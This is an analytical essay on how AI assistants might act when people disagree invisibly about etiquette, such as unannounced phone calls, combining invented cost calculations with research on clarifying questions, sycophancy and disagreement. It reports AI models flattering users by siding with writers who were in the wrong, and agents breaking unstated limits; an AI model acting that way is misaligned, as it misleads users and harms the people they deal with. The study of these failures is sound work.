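Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are the newest models in any of these tests, but they only wrote norms for another model to use. Their results show that they can recall relevant customs, but don't show whether they can estimate how many people reject them. Later models are generally more capable and may also be better at estimating disagreement, but this isn't guaranteed. GPT-5.4, for example, came out after GPT-5 and did slightly worse on both the size and the pattern of differences between societies.

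No published test seems to have asked a model to estimate both what percentage of people take each side on an everyday norm and how common each side believes its own view is. Polls such as Pew's could supply answers to the first question, but a model might have memorised the published figures, so a fair test would use a new poll. That poll would also have to ask respondents to estimate how many others share their view, which the etiquette polls have not done.

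## How should an assistant act when it does not know which rule the other person holds?

Even a perfect survey of phone etiquette would not reveal which rule a particular colleague follows. If 40% of people object to unannounced calls and an assistant knows nothing else about the colleague, it should assume a 40% chance that the colleague objects. Often the only other information it has is the user's opinion, which is easy to misread.

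### What one remark is evidence of

If the user says that phoning without warning is rude and that everyone knows it, the user almost certainly belongs to camp 2. The remark is much weaker evidence of what other people think, because people in both camps tend to think that most others agree with them.

How much the assistant can infer about other people from one user's view depends on what else it knows. With no other information, Dawes's calculation from a single user who objects would put the share of people who object at 67%. If a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has already found 400 who object, adding the user makes 401 out of 1,001. The same formula then gives (401 + 1) / (1,001 + 2), or 40.1%, so the user's view barely changes the estimate.

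The remark is somewhat better evidence about the user's own circle, since people who work together may share habits. Imagine that 60% of staff object to unannounced calls in half of all offices, and 20% object in the other half. An objector is then three times as likely to work in a strict office as in a relaxed one, so the chance that a given colleague objects is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%.

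If the user likes unannounced calls, the same reasoning gives 33%. A user who describes their own rule as universal should therefore move the assistant's estimate from 40% to either 50% or 33%, depending on the rule. A remark about this particular colleague, such as that she complained after the last call, should move it much further.

### Weighing a call against a text

The assistant also needs to consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an unwelcome call does 5 units of harm and a needless text does 1. These invented numbers match the utilities in the earlier example, where camp 2 valued its favourite reply at 5 and camp 1 valued its own at 1. If the colleague objects to a call with probability p, the expected harm is 5p for calling and 1 − p for texting. When p is 40%, that is 2.0 for calling and 0.6 for texting. Texting is better whenever p is above 1/6, or about 17%.

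Both of the office estimates, 33% and 50%, are above that threshold. The assistant should text first whichever rule the user considers universal.

More generally, if an unwelcome call costs c and a needless text costs t, texting is better when

p > t / (c + t).

| Situation | Unwelcome call | Needless text | Text if the chance of objection is above | Better choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 5 | 1 | 17% | Text |
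| Late in the evening | 20 | 1 | 5% | Text |
| Close colleague who forgives easily | 1 | 1 | 50% | Call |
| Colleague who finds typing difficult | 5 | 5 | 50% | Call |

Urgency makes texting a worse choice, whichever rule the colleague holds. If waiting for a reply adds a penalty of 2, the total penalty for texting is 2.6 and the assistant should call.

Nobody has measured how bad either mistake is, but if there is a 40% chance that a call would be unwelcome, texting is better as long as an unwelcome call is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless text.

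### When a question is worth asking

An assistant could also ask the user something before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate what a question is worth by comparing the best act after the answer with the best act now:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now),

where V is the expected utility of the best available act. The assistant asks only if this value exceeds the cost of the user's time and effort. In the phone-call example, the best act now is to text, at an expected cost of 0.6, so even an answer that settled the matter completely would be worth only 0.6. An answer that leaves texting as the best act is worth nothing.

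With the office figures, asking the user whether it would be all right to phone this colleague has no value, because texting is the better choice after either answer. A user who doesn't know the colleague's rule may still answer confidently from their own. Users in camp 1 will say yes and users in camp 2 will say no.

Asking the user does harm if the assistant believes the answer. When a user from camp 1 says yes, there is still a 33% chance that the colleague objects. Calling then has an expected loss of 1.67, compared with 0.67 for texting, so the assistant would have done better not to ask. Asking what percentage of people object would be safer, because camp 1's members guess 20% on average, which is still enough to make texting the better choice.

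It is better for the assistant to ask what the user has observed, such as whether this colleague has ever phoned them without texting first. Suppose that 70% of colleagues who like unannounced calls have done so, and 10% of those who object. If the user says yes, the chance that this colleague objects falls from 40% to about 9%, and the assistant should call. If the user says no, the chance rises to 67%, and the assistant should text. The expected loss falls from 0.6 to 0.38, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.22. A "no" is less conclusive than a "yes", because some people who like calls text first out of politeness.

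### How well do models ask?

Older models rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who was the president?", which can't be answered without a date. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for well over half of them. When simply given the questions, the models almost always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

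More recent models differ widely in how often they ask questions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a small set of office tasks with missing information and ran 100 sessions with each model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude asked halfway through.

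That is often too late. In another experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at different points. When the goal was unclear, clarifying it a tenth of the way through the work raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 40% to 78%, but clarifying it after 70% of the work made no difference. With a phone call, the information is needed even earlier, before the colleague's phone rings.

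Unstated rules seem especially difficult for assistants, and everyday norms are usually unstated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks in which some actions were off limits. With full instructions, the agents finished 77% of tasks and kept to the limits in 99% of runs. When the instructions left out the limits, the agents still finished 77.5% of tasks but kept to the limits in only 4.7% of runs. They could have asked whether any actions were off limits, but they rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

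Asking more often wouldn't be enough, because models also struggle to tell which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others only sounded as if they would. In one task, the best route depended on when the first vehicle had to be back, but not on when the second did. The models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that only seemed to matter.

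In 79 sessions with human operators, 43% of replies to a wrong plan also left out the fact that would have corrected it. An assistant that phones someone who dislikes phone calls may likewise learn that something went wrong but not what.

Training can improve a model's questions. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full image descriptions and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely with fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask programmers relevant questions that they can answer. The model performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

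In all of these tests, the person or simulated user who answered had the missing information, but a user who answers for a colleague may not. The most useful lesson for etiquette is therefore the requirement that the user be able to answer the question. A user can answer "How did she last get in touch?" but often can't answer "Would she mind?"

The assistant also needs an accurate starting probability, which *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports is key to deciding well whether to act or look for more information. Dong and colleagues take this probability from the language model. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. For manners, a survey would be a safer source because models are poor at estimating how people split on them.

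### Four policies

If no question settles the matter, the assistant could follow the user's rule, follow the local majority, choose the act that the strictest person would accept, or do what both people would agree to if they could discuss it. The table applies these policies to the phone-call example, assuming that the user's camp is unrelated to the colleague's. It also includes the option of sending a short message to ask how the colleague likes to be reached. Under the earlier utilities, that message results in a utility loss of 0.2 if the colleague is in camp 1 and 1 if the colleague is in camp 2.

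| Policy | What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's rule | Calls for users in camp 1, texts for users in camp 2 | 1.44 |
| Follow the local majority | Calls | 2.00 |
| Choose the act that offends least | Texts first | 0.60 |
| Do what both would agree to | Asks how the colleague likes to be reached | 0.52 |

The last two are too close to separate with invented numbers, but both are far better than the others here.

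The last policy is based on virtual bargaining. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot*, proposes that people avoid constant negotiation by imagining what they would agree to and then doing it. In one experiment he describes, a player can mark one of three boxes to help a partner find bananas and avoid scorpions, but the two can't discuss what a mark means. With one banana and two scorpions, players mark the banana. With two bananas and one scorpion, they typically switch to marking the scorpion, and their partners understand and open the other two boxes. Players switch much less often if they know that their partner hasn't been told how many bananas there are.

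Virtual bargaining therefore depends on common knowledge, meaning things that both people know and know that the other knows. People in an invisible disagreement lack this knowledge. A caller from camp 1 imagines negotiating with someone who likes calls and concludes that calls are fine, while a colleague from camp 2 imagines someone who dislikes them and concludes that everyone should text. Chater adds that conflicting interests make the problem harder, and that even a simple sale can become very difficult when neither side knows what the other would accept.

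An assistant with survey data can do something that neither person would think of, which is to simulate a negotiation between members of different camps. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest one way to score the result. For each possible agreement, the assistant multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement, and it chooses the highest product. Take a caller from camp 1 and a colleague from camp 2, with the earlier utilities and a value of zero for no agreement:

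- calling: 1 × 0 = 0
- texting first: 0 × 5 = 0
- asking: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

Asking ranks first, and it still would if either person's utilities were ten times larger. The assistant therefore doesn't have to know whether one person's irritation outweighs another's pleasure. Needing that comparison was the main weakness of average utility. As with MaxMin, though, a different zero point for the utilities could change which option ranks first.

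Levine and colleagues also prompted four models to reason in this way about 240 cases, such as whether an agent may open an absent collaborator's protected file. Simulated bargaining gave nearly perfect answers but produced the most text. Following rules took less text but failed more often when breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the same theory, so the test measures whether models can carry out the reasoning, not whether the people affected would accept the result.

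Asking the other person carries a social risk. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, give the example of someone who hands a friend a copy of their new book. Stressing too firmly that the book is on loan suggests the friend might try to keep it. "Do you mind being phoned?" could similarly imply the colleague is touchy. "Is a call or a message easier?" gets the same information and presents both answers as normal.

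### Drafting, acting and talking to the user

How well each policy works depends on who bears the consequences. In the first section, a user from camp 2 wanted a stern message to a colleague who had phoned without warning. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) calls someone in the colleague's position a "non-user", a person who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by what it writes or does.

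If the assistant follows the user's rule, it will draft a reprimand. By the earlier calculation, only about 6% of unannounced callers are knowingly breaking a rule they share, so the reprimand would nearly always reach someone who meant no harm. If the assistant follows the majority, it will tell the user to put up with the calls, although the user is entitled to prefer texts. Sending nothing would offend least, but the user would be interrupted again. The two colleagues would more plausibly agree on a request such as "I find it easier if you text before calling," which asks for what the user wants without accusing anyone. The user reads the draft before sending it and can make it sterner.

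An agent that contacts strangers on the user's behalf has no such check. Suppose it has to reach 100 tradespeople about a repair, and they split 60 to 40 like everyone else. The total burden would be 200 for phoning them all, 60 for texting first, and 52 for asking how they like to be reached. Nearly all of it falls on people who never chose to deal with the agent, so the user's preference for phone calls is a poor reason to make them.

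Levine and colleagues argue that agents should be only "reasonably" steerable by their users, and should refuse to harm others severely or obstruct other people's agents. That limit is too loose for etiquette, since an unwelcome call does no severe harm. But the user has a stake in the agent's manners. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a third party who isn't told they are dealing with an agent can treat the agent as the person it represents. Likewise, a tradesperson who finds the agent rude may blame the user for a rule the user never chose.

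When the assistant talks to its own user, following the user's rule works best. The user knows whether they like blunt corrections or frequent questions, so the assistant can ask and trust the answer. What most people prefer is only a starting point. If the assistant always chose the least offensive manner, it would pad every correction with apologies, even for users who prefer plain speaking.

*We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) proposes that AI agents should engage positively with users only if the users respect the norms of human relationships. This condition is easiest to defend for abuse, which nearly everyone condemns. If people are divided over a norm, an assistant that enforced it would be penalising users for holding the other view.

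### Would caution spread the strictest rule?

The main objection to caution is that it could change the norm. Suppose that everyone currently contacts colleagues according to their own rule, so that 40% of contacts begin with a text. If assistants take over half of all contacts and always text first, the share becomes

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100% = 70%.

A new employee who judges by what people do would conclude that 70% of colleagues object to unannounced calls. Some members of camp 1 might start texting to be polite. Calls would become rarer and more alarming, giving assistants even more reason to avoid them. In Chater's theory, such a habit could take hold because each tacit agreement sets a precedent for the next.

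The effect would also add up across many norms. If one person in ten objects to each of 20 ordinary acts, an assistant that avoids all 20 spares the average person two annoyances but withholds 18 acts they would have accepted.

Arguably, an assistant should weigh the expected harm of each option instead of always obeying the strictest person. If only 5% of people objected to unannounced calls, the expected harm would be 0.25 for calling and 0.95 for texting, so the assistant should call. This keeps very rare objections from deciding how the assistant treats everyone, but when 40% object, as with phone calls, the assistant should still text.

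A second reply is that the assistant needs to be cautious only until it learns the other person's preference. Suppose it texts each colleague the first time, asks what they prefer, and follows the answer for the next nine contacts. On average, (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of its contacts will begin with a text, close to the 40% of people who want one. This is probably the best answer to the objection, although it requires people to say what they prefer and the assistant to keep a record of it.

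Developers could also count the harm a rule does by spreading. Levine and colleagues include "universalization" among their methods, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If each needless text did an extra 0.5 of harm by making calls seem less acceptable, the threshold for texting would rise from 17% to 23%. At 40%, that extra harm would have to exceed 2.3 per text for calling to be the better choice.

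Following the majority wouldn't avoid the problem. If the assistants in the example always phoned, only 20% of contacts would begin with a text, and camp 2 would look half its real size. Any fixed policy that millions of people's assistants share will make one rule look more common than it is.

The evidence on whether this happens is indirect. *Whose Norms?* warns that models which put cultural norms first too often could reinforce conformity and social pressure, but the study measured what models choose, not how people behave afterwards. Huang and colleagues found that their agents mostly went ahead when nobody had stated the limits, which is the opposite of excessive caution. But those limits concerned files and data, and in the 90-society comparison models rated everyday behaviour slightly more strictly than people did. A direct test would place assistants with different policies in similar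 offices and ask staff, before and after, how many colleagues they think object to unannounced calls.

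## When should an assistant tell someone that others disagree?

An assistant also affects norms through what it tells people about them. Suppose a user from camp 2 asks, "Was my colleague rude to call without warning?" The assistant could agree. It could side with the majority and say the colleague did nothing wrong, since most people like such calls. Or it could explain that people are split and that each side tends to think its own rule is obvious.

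If the assistant says the call was rude, the user has one more reason to send a stern message or start avoiding the colleague. If it gives only the majority view, that the call was fine, the user may drop the complaint but also think there is nothing to ask for, so the calls continue. If it says that people disagree about such calls, the user can tell the colleague, without accusing anyone, that a text first would be easier.

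The colleague may consult an assistant too, perhaps to find out why the user sounded so cold on the phone.

| The assistant's reply | What the user hears | What the colleague hears |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with whoever asks | The call was rude | The user overreacted |
| Gives the majority's verdict | The call was fine | The call was fine |
| Explains the split | The colleague probably meant well | Some people strongly dislike such calls |

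If the assistant agrees with whoever asks, two people who disagree each become surer of their own rule, and their disagreement is even harder to see. If it gives everyone the majority's verdict instead, its answers are at least consistent, but it still agrees with the 60% of people in camp 1, who never find out that two in five of their colleagues strongly object.

An assistant's agreement can also distort a user's estimate of what other people think. By the urn formula, someone who objects to unannounced calls and knows nobody else's view should estimate that 67% of people object. If they count the assistant as a second objector, their estimate rises to (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. But an assistant that agrees with everyone would also have agreed with a user from camp 1, so its agreement is not evidence of what others think, and the estimate should stay at 67%.

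### How agreement affects a quarrel

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a form they call social sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

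The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of text. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed 47% of them on average.

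Two experiments measured how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute in which the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. They then saw an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum, and answered questions as if they were the writer. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who saw the supportive reply rated themselves about 2.0 points more in the right than those who saw the other reply, and about 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

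In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were 0.5 points less willing to make amends.

These experiments don't show what happens when an assistant explains that people are split. The first compared agreeing with people to telling them they were wrong, on questions where a forum had reached a clear verdict. The results are therefore stronger evidence against automatic agreement than for mentioning a disagreement. Both experiments also measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they later apologised.

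In an exploratory analysis that is closer to the phone-call example, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view, which is what the user lacks in an invisible disagreement.

In both experiments, people nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' preferences could therefore encourage sycophancy. For etiquette, this would add to the problem with pooled raters. A rater from camp 2 who compares "yes, that was rude" with "people differ about this" has two reasons to choose the first reply, because it is flattering and seems obviously true.

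### Talking to someone who disagrees

Learning about a disagreement helps most if the two people then talk, but people often expect such conversations to go badly. *Misplaced Divides* (Wald, Kardas and Epley, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,264 adults in the United States. In the first, 450 people imagined a ten-minute conversation with a stranger about a topic such as abortion, climate change or belief in God. They rated how enjoyable, informative, awkward and hostile it would be, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, where higher was better. The average score was 6.9 for a stranger who agreed with them and 3.4 for one who disagreed.

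These expectations affected whether people wanted to discuss the topic. On a scale from −5 (try very hard to avoid the topic) to 5 (try very hard to discuss it), people averaged 0.3 with someone who agreed with them and −1.5 with someone who disagreed.

In the second experiment, the researchers had strangers discuss one of these topics in a Chicago laboratory. The 198 participants recorded their expectations beforehand and their experience afterwards. Across the experiments, people underestimated how positive the conversations would be, especially when they disagreed. They expected to have less in common with the other person than they actually had, and they overlooked how much conversation brings people together. Wald and colleagues suggest that the mistake persists because people never find out how the conversations they avoid would have gone.

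Knowing that a stranger disagreed made people less willing to talk. If an assistant tells a user that a colleague follows a different rule, the user may decide to say nothing too. The assistant might do better to also suggest an easy opening line and mention that such conversations often go better than people expect.

The strangers who discussed abortion in these experiments hadn't wronged each other, whereas a user who brings up an unwelcome call is commenting on a colleague's behaviour. The colleague may take it as criticism, and the two must go on working together. But few people build their identity around phone etiquette, so there may be less hostility to fear. Wald and colleagues cite earlier experiments somewhat closer to manners, in which people asked strangers sensitive questions such as "How much is your salary?" These conversations also went better than people expected. Nobody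 seems to have run the same test on colleagues with opposite rules of etiquette.

### Mistaken or merely different

People may also react differently to a disagreement depending on how they understand it. Molnar and Loewenstein (2026), in *The difference between ‘agree to disagree’ and ‘you’re wrong’*, describe four studies with more than 2,000 US adults. In one, some participants recalled a person whose belief differed from theirs, and others recalled a person whose belief they considered incorrect. One participant in the first group remembered disagreeing about whether couples should live together before marriage, and saw this as a difference in priorities. Someone in the second group had a friend who thought soda and fast food were harmless. The second group reported having been much more disturbed, frustrated and upset than the first.

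People might have recalled worse quarrels when asked about incorrect beliefs. Another study addressed this by giving everyone the same short story, such as one about a neighbour who thought a politician was corrupt. The researchers changed only whether they described the neighbour's belief as different or incorrect, and people were considerably more disturbed by the "incorrect" version.

The distinction also helped predict whom people would avoid. Participants read a social media post that opposed their views on a subject such as climate change or policing. Those who were more confident that its author was wrong were more inclined to avoid, distrust or block the author. Confidence that the author merely had a different belief did not predict avoidance.

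In an invisible disagreement over manners, each person at first thinks the other is either mistaken about the rule or ignoring it. An assistant that explains the disagreement gives the user a third possibility, that the colleague follows a different rule. If Molnar and Loewenstein's results apply to manners, this should make the user less upset.

These findings may apply better to manners than to some political questions, because whether a call needs a warning has no factual answer, unlike whether immigrants commit more crime. But a user who considers a rule obvious might not accept that the colleague's rule is merely different. Participants in the story study had no comparable stake in whether their fictional neighbour was right.

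Molnar and Loewenstein also warn that people who defend a preference with facts can turn a difference in priorities into a dispute about who is right. A user who calls colleagues unannounced and learns that 60% of people like such calls could quote the figure to a colleague who objects. Quoting it would do the same damage as the user's original belief that everyone agrees. An assistant can reduce this risk by explaining why people follow each rule, since "some people find a call quicker, and others can't easily stop what they're doing" is harder to use against someone than a percentage.

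Seeing another person's rule as different rather than wrong may help less when people live together. In the social media study, participants found it harder to imagine a close relationship, such as a marriage, with someone whose beliefs differed from theirs, even if they didn't think those beliefs were false. Flatmates who discover they have opposite rules about guests may understand each other better and still not want to live together.

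### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), models shouldn't give an answer merely because the user would welcome it. They may argue for one side on request, but should otherwise be objective.

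The first instruction rules out agreeing that the colleague was rude just to please the user. The second is less restrictive, because someone who asks "Was my colleague rude?" could be asking the assistant to take a side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec also defines honesty to include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A flat yes or no would not meet that definition if the answer depends on which rule the colleague follows.

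The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that fits the phone-call example closely. According to the passage, a model can raise considerations such as the chance that a user will later regret sending an angry email, and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The criticism in the passage applies both to a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and to one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

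Both warnings are relevant to the user who wants help with a stern message. An assistant that writes the reprimand without comment may be seeking approval. If it quietly writes a much milder message, it makes the decision for the user. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by mentioning that the colleague may follow a different rule and then letting the user choose the tone.

Two earlier changes to the Spec are also relevant here. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user's claim that everybody knows to text first is such a premise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting people's connections to the wider world, whose examples include relationship advice.

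The new Spec is less helpful for deciding which etiquette an assistant should treat as correct. Newsroom America reports that one of the Spec's values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. This works well for norms that nearly everyone shares, such as not laughing out loud in a library. But people hold two conflicting norms about phone calls, so an assistant that follows one will break the other. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

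Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz discusses its approach to honesty alongside a strict personal code that permits false statements only in special cases such as games, brief jokes or playing devil's advocate. Mowshowitz also notes that many good people tell white lies more freely. An assistant that followed such a code could sympathise with a user about the interruption, but couldn't call the colleague inconsiderate just to be kind.

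Models don't always follow these documents. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships.

### Reasons to say nothing

An assistant that added a note about disagreement to every answer about manners would soon become tiresome. Someone who asks how to word a birthday invitation doesn't need to know that people differ about how early to send one. OpenAI reported in its release notes that it reduced unnecessary caveats in a March 2026 model update in response to user feedback. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that assistants act as thoughtful advisers and leave the decision to the user, but warns them against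 being annoying or pushing an agenda.

A user may also want sympathy rather than a survey of other people's views, and the assistant can sympathise without taking sides. The user is the authority on whether the call was annoying, so the assistant can accept that it was without adding that the colleague should have known better. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the effects of sycophancy held for both humanlike and machine-like replies. This suggests that the harm comes from endorsing the user's behaviour, and that an assistant can be warm without causing it.

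A harder objection is that telling people about a disagreement could weaken a useful rule. Pew found that 77% of US adults think smoking around other people is rarely or never acceptable. A smoker who learns that about 22% accept it at least sometimes might take this as permission. The assistant should then explain the reason for the rule, which is that smoke harms bystanders however many of them object.

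For phone calls, the effect of telling people about the disagreement would depend on who is told. People who call unannounced guess that 20% of people object, while those who object guess that 70% do. The true figure is 40%, so learning it should make callers more careful and objectors more forgiving. People would then enforce the rule against unannounced calls less strictly but might follow it more often. No published study seems to have tested whether this happens with a disputed rule of etiquette.

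The assistant could also be wrong about the split, since current models are much better at estimating average opinions than at estimating how people divide. It might report a disagreement about something that nearly everyone condemns, and so excuse a person who knew better. But the error would have to be very large to matter. The earlier calculation assumed that 10% of people who object to unannounced calls make them anyway. In that case, an unannounced caller is more likely to be following a different rule than breaking a shared one as long as fewer than about 91% of people object. If the assistant estimated that 40% object, its advice would still be sound even if the true share were 90%. If half of all objectors phone without warning anyway, the threshold falls to about 67%, and the same estimate could still be 25 points too low without making the advice wrong.

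The assistant rarely needs to give an exact figure. "Many people see this differently" can be true across a wide range of splits of opinion, while "40% of people object" is probably false unless it comes from a poll. If a good poll exists, the assistant should name it so that the user can judge whether it applies to their office.

### When it is worth speaking up

The objections are mostly about how often an assistant should mention disagreement, and a rough calculation can help to decide. Let d be the chance that the other person follows a different rule, and a the chance that the user will act on the belief that everyone shares theirs. Let e be the chance that hearing about the split would change what the user does, and h the harm that this would prevent. If k is the cost of reading an extra sentence or two, the assistant should mention the split when

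d × a × e × h > k.

Because the left-hand side is a product, the information isn't worth giving if any one factor is close to zero. So an assistant should speak up only when people really disagree (d), the user is about to act on a false belief (a), and acting on it could harm the relationship (h). The numbers in the table are invented, except for 0.94, which follows from the earlier calculation that about 6% of unannounced callers are knowingly breaking a shared rule. The units are the same as before, so a needless text counts as a loss of 1, and k is 0.2.

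| Situation | d | a | e | h | Expected benefit | Mention the split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is about to send a colleague a stern message | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 1.41 | Yes |
| The user is grumbling about a colleague and plans to do nothing | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.14 | No |
| The user is about to be curt with a caller they will never meet again | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.14 | No |
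| The colleague agreed to text first but has phoned again | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.08 | No |

An assistant could easily get the case in the last row wrong. People's differing views on phone calls help to explain the colleague's first call, but once two people have agreed on a rule, other people's views no longer excuse breaking it. Telling this user that people see phone calls differently would sound like taking the colleague's side. The same is true when someone keeps calling late at night after the user has asked them to stop.

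The least certain factor is e, because Krueger and Clement's students changed their estimates very little even after seeing the true percentages. However, the user in the first row doesn't need an accurate estimate. It may be enough for them to accept that this colleague could have meant well. If e were only 0.05, the expected benefit would be 0.24, still slightly more than the cost.

The user's words can help the assistant estimate a. Someone who writes that a colleague "obviously" knew better, or that "nobody" phones without warning any more, probably believes that the rule is universal. Someone who writes "I know some people like calls, but I can't stand them" already knows that people disagree and needs only help with the message. Telling the user about the disagreement is most useful just before they send a reprimand or make another call.

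A user from camp 1 can meet the same conditions. Suppose they ask how to reply to a colleague who was short with them on the phone, and mention that they plan to ring again to clear the air. That would repeat the act that caused the offence, so the assistant should point out that some people strongly dislike unannounced calls.

These conditions apply when the assistant volunteers the information. A user who asks directly whether a colleague was rude is already asking about the rule, and the assistant can't honestly answer with a plain yes or no, but the answer can still be short. If the user is only grumbling, one sentence is enough: "That sounds annoying, though some people think of a quick call as friendly." If the user is about to write to the colleague, the assistant can add that people on each side tend to think their rule is obvious, and suggest asking the colleague to text next time.
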